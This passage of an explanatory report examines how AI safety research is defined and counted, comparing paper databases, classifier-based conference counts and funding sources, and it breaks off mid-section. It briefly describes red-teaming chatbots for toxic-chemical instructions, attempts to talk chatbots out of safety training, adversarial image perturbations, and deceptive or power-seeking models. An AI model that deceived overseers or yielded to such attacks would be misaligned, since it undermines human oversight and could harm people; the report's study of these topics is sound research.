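# How AI safety research output, funding and researcher outlook have changed over time

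## What is counted, and how the field grew up

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technical researchers study the systems themselves and try to make them more predictable or harder to misuse. Others work on policy, governance and advocacy, such as proposals to license the largest models. People in the field disagree about which harms qualify, so totals for papers, workers and funding depend heavily on what each count includes.

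### What the researchers do

Much of the current technical work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers create these models by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Even they find the resulting model hard to interpret.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained model. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher records the numbers the model computes on the way to that answer, replaces some of them with the numbers from a sentence about the Colosseum, and checks whether the answer changes to "Rome". If it does, those numbers probably encode which landmark the sentence is about. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini,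 2025), the hope is that people who know the procedure a model follows can predict and steer it better. That would matter most where outward behaviour is poor evidence, as with a deceptive system.

Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a toxic chemical, first openly and then under some pretext, and record how often it gives usable instructions. Researchers call this red-teaming when the tester acts as a malicious user.

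In alignment training, developers change the model itself so that it behaves as people want. In one common method, people read pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. The method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than write one. It works less well when the answers are too difficult for the people judging them to follow, a problem that a separate line of work, scalable oversight, tries to solve.

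### Where the field ends

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two conceptions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development and use of AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. They find that many researchers profess the Safety Conception but act on the Catastrophic Conception.

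*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online post last updated in January 2025, defines AI safety narrowly. It covers research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks (human extinction or something comparably bad), and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, also deliberately neglects safety problems that do not threaten humanity's existence.

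The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses one of the broader definitions of AI safety research. It counts all research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects, including work on robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values.

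However, a broad definition can exclude work that a narrower one includes. ETO excludes indirect effects such as AI destabilising governments, which someone worried about catastrophe might well want to include. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, which would rule out some of the documents that shaped the field. It also leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which would presumably count under the Safety Conception.

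The case for defining AI safety broadly is partly political. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and argued that a focus on extinction shuts out people who approach safety from other angles. They also expect it to mislead the public and to turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that where the field's boundary is drawn affects research priorities and whose advice reaches policymakers. Researchers already collaborate mostly within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies discrimination, accountability and other present harms.

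The best argument for a narrow count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which objects that AI safety ignores racial harm but still uses the narrow definition for measurement, because that definition determines which risks oblige AI companies to act under their own policies. It also puts general gains in reliability in a separate class so that they are not counted as safety. This seems right for measuring whether work on dangerous AI has grown. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review deals with noise and outliers in data, an old concern of ordinary machine learning, and a rise in such papers would be weak evidence of that growth. It may still be better policy to keep the field broad.

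### A borderline paper

The effect of the choice is easiest to see on a single paper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a fast way to make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give a wrong answer. They take a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and compute, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error. Then they shift every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

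η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *J* measures the error, θ stands for the model's internal numbers, ε is the size of the shift and η is the resulting change to the picture. No pixel changes visibly, but the effects of the small changes add up across a great many pixels. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) retells, a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and an altered version, which looks the same to a person, "gibbon" with 99.3%. Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained a digit-reading network on altered images, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

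Their abstract and introduction mention blind spots in training and lower test error, but not harm to anyone. Even so, ETO's rules include adversarial examples as a safety topic, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list adversarial attacks among their eight types of safety risk. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) stresses "long-term and long-tail risks", but it too treats adversarial robustness as a core problem, since an attacker could use the same weakness to evade a malware detector. Silva would leave out the adversarial examples paper, because Silva's rules count adversarial robustness as reliability when the system is a narrow vision model and as safety when it is a language model or an agent.

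Under that last rule, a researcher who spent 2019 fooling image classifiers and 2024 fooling chatbots would enter Silva's count only in 2024, though the work had hardly changed. Some of the growth in a narrow count may therefore reflect machine learning's overall shift to language models.

Borderline papers are not rare either. When Silva reclassified papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% kept that label. Most of the others moved to reliability or general machine learning. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a share of safety papers for 2025 that is roughly twice Silva's, at an overlapping set of conferences. It finds that information hazards are the largest safety topic.

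### Input, output, outcome and outlook

Even if people agree on the field's boundary, they can measure different things within it. Input is the people and money that go into research, and whatever the money buys, such as computing power and office space. Output is what researchers produce, mainly papers and tools. An outcome is a reduction in risk. Outlook is what researchers say about when powerful AI systems will arrive, how dangerous they will be, and whether safety work is succeeding.

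Research output should not be mistaken for outcome, which is the most common confusion among these measures. Work on adversarial images shows the difference. Researchers published many attacks, defences and explanations after 2014, but seven years on, Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences were still struggling to keep pace with attacks. A paper from February 2026 was still titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), convolutional networks being a standard type of image classifier. This doesn't prove that the research achieved nothing, because nobody knows how fragile today's systems would be without it. Measuring an outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which a list of publications can't provide.

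Changes in researchers' outlook also need careful interpretation. A researcher may grow gloomier because safety work is failing, or because AI is advancing faster than expected even though safety work is going well.

### A short history

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the idea of machines escaping human control was largely speculation until about 2000. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first set out to build safe advanced AI and later turned to studying the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* still described the field as these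 two small institutes and a few newer groups.

Large donations began in 2015. The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received grants by July. OpenAI was founded in December. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) discussed accidents rather than superintelligence. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker, or covers up a mess so as not to see it. Machine-learning researchers could run experiments on problems like these.

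Safety teams also formed inside AI companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Much of the field developed outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls its own intellectual ecosystem. Many of the field's discussions took place on web forums.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and safety research surged over the next two years. In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States set up its own institute. AISI later had ten papers at a single NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2026 AI safety drew wide public attention, and in November Silva described it as the dominant framing for assessing AI, overshadowing AI ethics.

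### What each kind of evidence can answer

Because of this history, no single record covers the whole field. For example, conference proceedings leave out work posted on web forums, and grant databases leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

| Evidence | What it measures | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | Output | How much do researchers publish, on which topics, and is safety's share of all AI papers rising? |
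| Headcounts | Input | How many people do this work, and for whom? |
| Grant records and budgets | Input | Who pays, how much, and for what? |
| Surveys of AI researchers in general | Outlook | What does the wider profession expect of AI, and how much does it value safety work? |
| Surveys and public acts of safety researchers | Outlook | Do the people closest to the work think it is succeeding? |
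| Tests of safety methods | Outcome, at best indirectly | Do the methods work, and do they still work on newer systems? |

The two rows on surveys need the most caution. People who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it (a selection effect), and a change of wording alone can change the answers (a framing effect). Public acts such as resignations and open letters also have a selection problem, since researchers who are content with their employer rarely announce it.

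## Paper counts across the whole scholarly literature

The main research databases have no category for AI safety, so anyone counting papers on the subject must first find them. The three usual methods in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations, are searching for words, grouping papers by their citations, and choosing papers by hand. The resulting totals range from a few hundred to more than 50,000.

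### Searching for words

In a keyword search, a researcher asks a database for every paper with at least one of the chosen terms in its title, abstract or keywords, then removes duplicates and obvious mistakes. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus, a large database of mostly peer-reviewed work, for only two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI". It found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. The yearly count rose from 10 in 2017 to 45 in 2022, 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. Of the 608 documents, 81.58% dated from 2021 or later.

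Searching for only two phrases misses safety research that uses neither. For example, neither appears in the abstract of the 2014 paper that introduced the fast method for fooling image classifiers. Authors who prefer the term are also overrepresented. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote 25 of the 608 documents, and Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution. Neither university is among the ten largest producers in ETO's much broader count, where Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua lead. "AI safety" also became a far more common label after 2022, so some of the jump from 45 documents to 198 probably comes from authors who adopted it for work they would have done anyway.

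A longer list of search terms finds more safety papers but also more irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller tried a list of 114 safety terms, including "reward hacking", "explainability" and "testing", on papers they had already labelled by hand. The list matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety.

The terms did better in actual use. Together with a similar list for AI ethics, they matched 11,831 of 102,329 conference papers, and a language model that read the abstracts then rejected 5,389 as irrelevant. The error depended heavily on the discipline, as the model rejected about 65% of matches from computational linguistics conferences but only 11 of 613 from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A keyword count can therefore rise or fall just because a database includes more papers from one discipline than before.

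### Following citations

Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, even when they use different terms. Software can sort millions of papers into clusters that are densely linked by citations, and a researcher then decides which clusters are about safety.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers its goals from people's behaviour or feedback. To find relevant clusters of papers, Toner and Acharya began with keywords from three overviews of the field, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common across machine learning. In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters.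 They then judged a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of those abstracts were relevant.

| Area | Clusters kept | Papers | Estimated relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The total of 15,197 includes every paper in the eight clusters, relevant or not. By these estimates, roughly one in six is not relevant, and the appendix puts the relevant share at only 56% and 59% in two of the reward learning clusters. Much of the research in those two clusters seems to aim at making robots more responsive to their users. The total also excludes a cluster of 1,268 papers that includes two of the field's best-known works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya described this cluster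 in an appendix but left it out of the total because it was not mainly technical work in any of the three areas. The count also misses relevant papers that mostly cite ordinary machine learning research, because the method places them in clusters that are not about safety.

The clusters show roughly when the technical work took off. Those on robustness contain almost no papers from before 2014 and grow quickly from about 2017, mostly with work on adversarial examples. Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the decade, with the European Union close behind the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 data protection law may have helped, because it raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. If they are right, some of this growth came from legal compliance and had little to do with fear of dangerous AI.

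This count would be difficult to extend to later years because citations from new papers change the clusters. After a major update in August 2021, the original eight no longer existed in the same form.

### Choosing by hand

Hand selection usually also starts with a broad search, but a person then reads the results. For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Scopus and a second database, Web of Science. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 through snowball sampling, starting from 11 influential papers and following citations to others.

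They then read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They rejected papers that gave no clear safety motive or were tied to a single application. This screening is the best protection against irrelevant work, though it depends on authors saying why they did the research. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and web forums such as LessWrong.

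In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the same two researchers later looked for the missing preprints (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They applied the same criteria to the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, and to the work of selected individuals, and added 1,397 papers, for a total of 1,780. The list more than quadrupled largely because they looked in more places, so comparing the two totals reveals very little about growth. A hand-made list also depends on whom its compilers think to look up, and would probably miss a productive university group that no earlier survey mentioned. Such lists are more useful for studying the topics of safety research than for measuring its volume.

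### The largest count

The most widely quoted figures come from ETO, which draws on CSET's merged corpus. The corpus holds over 260 million publications from six databases, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. ETO explains that staff first labelled a sample of articles by whether they were about safety. They then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept those that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels. ETO then ran the classifier on every AI article with an English title or abstract.

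ETO considered the year of publication as one of the clues for its rules. A rule that treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety would itself create some of the apparent growth in the paper counts. ETO also warns that the classifier produces false positives and calls its numbers estimates.

| Years | Safety articles | Growth from first year to last | Share of all AI articles | Citations per safety article |
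|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 33 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 28 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | – | about 3% (implied) | – |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. In both editions, the average AI article had 16 citations. The third row is a calculation from ETO's current country tables. According to ETO, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, and Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of all kinds, 25% of the total. Dividing each count by its share gives about 56,000 safety articles and 1.8 million AI articles overall.

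The editions in the table are not consistent with each other, so comparing figures within one edition is safer than reading the table downwards as a single series. American organisations contributed to 40% of the articles in the first edition, or about 12,000, and to 30% in the second, or about 13,500. In the third the number is 11,829. American safety output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have increased the total. The most likely reason for the fall is that ETO changed its data between the second and third editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations.

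A typical AI safety paper is cited far less than the average, because a few papers receive most of the citations. In the current data, about a seventh of American safety articles receive roughly two-thirds of all citations to American safety articles.

For 2022, Azmi and colleagues found 45 papers and ETO's classifier found over 7,000, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Yet the two counts grew by similar percentages between 2017 and 2022, 350% for the phrase search and 315% for the classifier. The agreement may be partly luck, since two more Scopus papers in 2017 would have cut the first figure to 275%. Still, both counts roughly quadrupled, and it's hard to see how wording alone would produce that increase in a classifier trained on so many different topics.

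### Growth and share

A fourfold increase does not by itself mean that researchers give safety a higher priority. Suppose they publish 1,000 AI papers one year, including 20 on safety, and 2,000 a few years later, including 40 on safety. The number of safety papers has doubled, but safety's share is still 2%. If only 30 of the later papers were on safety, the number would still have grown by half, but the share would have fallen to 1.5%.

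The change in share depends on both growth rates:

later share ÷ earlier share = (1 + growth in safety papers) ÷ (1 + growth in all AI papers)

The number of AI articles published per year grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, and the six-year total was about 1.2 million, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. AI safety research grew by 315%, so its share of annual AI papers nearly doubled (4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9).

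ETO's figure of 2% covers all six years together, so it doesn't show how safety's share of AI research changed. DailyAI gives about 1,800 safety papers for 2017. If AI research grew steadily over the period, safety's share rose from about 1.4% that year to a little over 2.5% in 2022. The text accompanying ETO's figure stresses how small the share is, and "still a drop in the bucket" is a fair description of its size, but the phrase obscures the growth.

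Other AI topics have grown quickly too. According to ETO, the number of articles on AI in medicine grew by 213% between 2019 and 2024, and the number on large language models grew by 886%. A large percentage increase in safety articles therefore does not by itself show that researchers have given safety special attention.

Using shares instead of raw counts removes only some of the distortion. If AI tools make it easier to write papers on, say, medical imaging than on safety, safety's share will fall even if nobody has lost interest in it. The opposite could happen too. Raw counts are still the right measure for some purposes. For example, 7,000 papers probably contain more useful findings than 1,800, regardless of how many papers the rest of AI produces.

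### Differences between countries

ETO's country tables allow the same comparison within each country. The last column here divides a country's safety articles by all its AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
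| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all six countries, so the rise in its share is unlikely to come from a change in which countries publish most. China and India account for a growing part of AI research, and safety's share is low in both, which if anything held the worldwide share down. The United States has the highest share and the slowest growth.

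The Chinese figures are the least certain. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. Like every count of published work, the Almanac also omits unpublished military and commercial research.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, keeps a much narrower count of Chinese technical papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, on topics that included making language models forget dangerous knowledge and testing them for power-seeking. Concordia's July 2026 report put the number at around 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety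 Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Under ETO's broad definition, China averaged about 94 papers a month over 2019–2024.

Two single months are weak evidence of a trend because conference deadlines shift papers between months, but the earlier six-month average makes the rise more convincing. The count rose almost fourfold in about two years, from nearly 15 to 57, so frontier safety would have gained share even if all Chinese AI publishing had doubled in that time. The work is also spread across many institutions. The 2024 report named 11 key research groups, and the 2026 report named 28, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

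### How much of the count is AI ethics

ETO's broad definition covers bias and fairness, so its count includes some AI ethics papers. Of the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Counting all of them as safety papers would give more than twice the number that matched only safety terms.

The two groups mostly don't work as a single community, which weakens the case for a combined count. Azmi and colleagues found that computer scientists had written with ethicists or legal scholars in under 7% of the co-authored papers. Roytburg and Miller linked co-authors in a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

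The rest of their evidence for a deep split is weaker than they suggest. They stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which does indicate some separation. But the figure was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, who were thus slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. Also, 51% of authors in the network had used terms from both lists.

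Safety and ethics papers may also be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The similarity increased over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain part of the recent change.

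They found that both fields are concerned with interpretability, though they approach it differently. Ethics researchers often ask whether a person refused a loan by an automated system can understand the explanation and act on it. Safety researchers more often look inside a model to monitor or control it. A search for "explainability" returns both kinds of paper, so a rising count of interpretability papers doesn't necessarily mean that more people are trying to understand how advanced models work.

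## Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model instead of search terms to count safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. The model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

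Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. Other researchers review the full papers submitted, and roughly a quarter are accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in its main track that year. Conferences suit a comparison over time because each one publishes a complete list of accepted papers, whereas a database's coverage can change.

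### How the language model sorted the papers

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which here means work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which takes in most ordinary machine-learning research

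A search for "explainability" would return both papers that look inside a chatbot for signs of deception and papers on explaining a refused loan. This scheme can separate them, with the deception papers in the first class and the loan papers in the second or third. Its line between safety and ethics is close to Roytburg and Miller's, which places deceptive behaviour and existential risk under safety, and present harms and social bias under ethics. Its definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's, under which much of the second class would count as safety research.

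The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, and scored how central safety was to the work on a seven-point scale. Every safety paper counts equally in the totals regardless of its score, even if it is only partly about safety. Finally, the researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for the organisations and funders behind them.

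They acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They revised the model's instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check individual decisions. But they don't report the model's error rate on papers labelled by people, which would have been more useful than the reasoning.

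The 8.3% level is therefore less certain than the trend. *Brainrot* gives a share for 2025 that is about twice Silva's, and slightly different instructions might have changed this count by as much. The trend is more certain because the same model applied the same instructions to every year.

### The yearly totals

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
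| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row does not yet include papers from NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS was due to tell authors its decisions on 24 September, but the conference runs from 6 to 13 December, according to NeurIPS (2026).

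The absence of NeurIPS affects the number of safety papers for 2026 far more than their share. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them are about safety, it will add about 440 safety papers, for a total of roughly 1,440. If only 6.1% are about safety, as at the three conferences together in 2025, the overall share for 2026 will fall to about 7.6%.

The gap also makes the latest growth look smaller than it was. The table shows 34% more safety papers in 2026 than in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers three conferences and the 2026 figure covers only two. Excluding the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, the 2025 total was 6,959 papers, all from ICLR and ICML. The researchers found similar shares of safety papers at all three conferences, so about 420 of those 6,959 were probably safety papers. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML more than doubled in a year.

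### Bigger conferences and a bigger share

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Part of the rise came from the growth of the conferences and part from the growth in safety's share of them:

999 ÷ 9 = (11,979 ÷ 2,701) × (8.34% ÷ 0.333%)

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

If safety had kept its 2019 share, the larger conferences of 2026 would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

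The conferences grew because more people submitted papers, not because reviewers became more lenient. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers this year, a rate of 27%.

The figure of 25 is sensitive to small changes because it depends on only nine safety papers in 2019. With two more it would have been about 20, and with two fewer about 32. Starting from 2023, when there were already 101 safety papers, gives a more reliable result. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of safety papers rose 9.9-fold, as the conferences grew 1.8-fold and the share of safety papers grew 5.5-fold. That increase in share is still large, and a handful of unusual papers can't explain it.

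The share rose most in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious explanation, and the timing fits. Conference papers appear months after their authors finish them. The deadline for NeurIPS 2026, for example, was 6 May, seven months before the conference. With similar delays in 2023, most of that year's papers date from before ChatGPT's release or from the first six months after it. The 2024 conferences were the first at which most authors had had time to start and finish a project in response.

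### Could the classifier's mistakes explain the rise?

A language model classified the 55,794 abstracts, and it will have got some of them wrong. If all nine papers it labelled as safety in 2019 were about something else, it mislabelled 9 of that year's 2,701 papers, or one in 300. At the same rate, about 40 of the 11,979 papers from 2026 would be wrongly labelled as safety. That would leave 959 safety papers, still 8.0% of the year's total.

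An even harsher assumption is that all 101 papers counted as safety papers in 2023 were misclassified. At that error rate, about 183 papers would be wrongly counted in 2026, and removing them would still leave safety papers with a 6.8% share. Random misclassification at a steady rate therefore can't explain the increase.

The error rate may not have been steady, however. The classifier is most likely to mislabel papers close to the boundary, such as work on making chatbots more truthful or reliable, and there are far more of these now than in 2019. If half of the 2026 papers were about language models and the classifier wrongly labelled 5% of those as safety papers, there would be about 300 false positives, and the true share would be 5.8% instead of 8.3%. The level would then be seriously overstated, but the share would still have risen about 17-fold, even if all nine papers from 2019 were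 genuine safety papers.

The growth could also be exaggerated if the model missed safety papers from 2019. A 2019 paper on how a robot can learn by trial and error without trying anything harmful may well have counted as safety research at the time, but a model with instructions about advanced systems and misalignment could easily classify it as reliability research. For the share to have already been 8.3% in 2019, there would have to have been 225 safety papers that year. The model found 9, so it would have had to miss 216. If it missed half, there were 18, and the share rose 12.5-fold instead of 25-fold.

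The direction of the trend is well established, but its size is still uncertain. Having people label a sample of a few hundred papers from the early and late years, without knowing the model's answers, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### New research or new wording

None of these tests can detect a change in how researchers describe their work. For example, a team with a method for altering a single fact that a language model has learned might have presented it in a 2021 abstract as an efficient way to correct outdated information. In 2025, the same team might present nearly the same method as a way to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The classifier would label only the second paper as safety research, and both classifications would be correct given the evidence available to it.

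Authors have reasons to start citing safety as a motivation. The subject became prominent after 2022, and a sentence about it takes almost no effort to add. *You should go to ML conferences*, an online post that urges safety researchers to attend, observes that safety concerns are part of the stated motivation for hundreds of papers and takes this as a sign that parts of the field have become mainstream. Hundreds of papers could also cite safety if many authors had changed only the opening of their abstracts and not their research.

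The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older hand-made list of the literature, applied a stricter standard. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. One of the people behind the list called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and said they would probably exclude the papers if deciding again. Their reason was that they thought the work would have happened even if the dangers of transformative AI had not motivated anyone to do research, not that its quality was poor.

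Asking whether safety motivated a paper is the right way to find out if concern about AI has changed what researchers do. But motive is nearly impossible to judge from an abstract, and the question can give odd results for Hendrycks, who led *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, one of the field's better-known agendas. Some people in the field reject the question altogether. They argue that technical content matters more than motive, and that some research with no safety motive is more useful for reducing extreme risks than research that has one. They would count a paper relabelled as safety work if its method helps.

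Anyone who counts the later version of the paper as safety research would also have to count the earlier version, about outdated information, and the measured growth would shrink. Either standard works if it applies to every year. The classifier comes closest to measuring how many authors present their work as safety research, and that number can rise much faster than the amount of safety research.

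New wording is unlikely to explain everything. Some of the work, such as attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety training, could hardly have existed in 2019 because there were no such chatbots to attack. Information on who wrote the papers also helps put a limit on the problem.

### Who writes the papers

To identify the organisations behind each safety paper, the researchers searched its first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and classified the organisation as employing an author, supporting the work or only being mentioned. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the researchers could obtain, about 600 had a confirmed connection to a name on the list.

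In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had backing from the listed organisations. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The researchers describe this share as "slightly shrinking", which understates a fall of almost three-quarters.

The first figure deserves little weight because it is based on only nine papers. A single different decision would have changed it from 56% to 44% or 67%. Treating the nine papers as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 81%, so the 40-point fall in the share is only a rough estimate.

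The share still falls when 2026 is compared with 2019 to 2025 as a whole, rather than with 2019 alone. If the total of about 600 uses the same criterion as the yearly figures, about 450 of the roughly 1,330 safety papers from 2019 to 2025 had a backer on the list. That is about a third, twice the share in 2026.

Missing data can't explain the drop either. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. They also couldn't retrieve 45 ICML papers whose titles had changed before publication. If all 45 had come from listed organisations, the share would have been just under 20%.

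Papers from the listed organisations rose from 5 to 150, while papers from everyone else rose from 4 to 804, so about 85% of the increase came from outside the list. The list includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which do much besides safety, and Mila, a large university-linked AI institute in Montreal, so the share of papers from organisations that work only on safety must be smaller than 16%.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that estimates of the field's size were too low because they left out research from outside effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, which supplied much of the field's early staff and money. One estimate it discusses excluded everyone who worked on subjects such as verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. The conference study found only four safety papers from outside the listed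 organisations in 2019, partly because it puts research on reliability for its own sake in a different class. By 2026 the outside contribution was large even under this narrow definition.

Relabelling is also most likely in this outside growth, because a university group that already studied language models could adopt safety terms without changing much else, whereas a safety organisation had those aims from the start. Treating every paper from outside the list as relabelled would overstate the effect, but even then, the listed organisations' papers rose from 0.19% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.25% in 2026, nearly sevenfold. The 2019 figure is again based on only five papers, so the multiple is rough, but it suggests that relabelling explains some but not all of the 25-fold rise.

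### Leading a paper or joining one

The ranking of organisations depends on which papers count as theirs. The researchers made one ranking that counts only the papers an organisation presumably led, and another that counts every paper with at least one author affiliated with the organisation.

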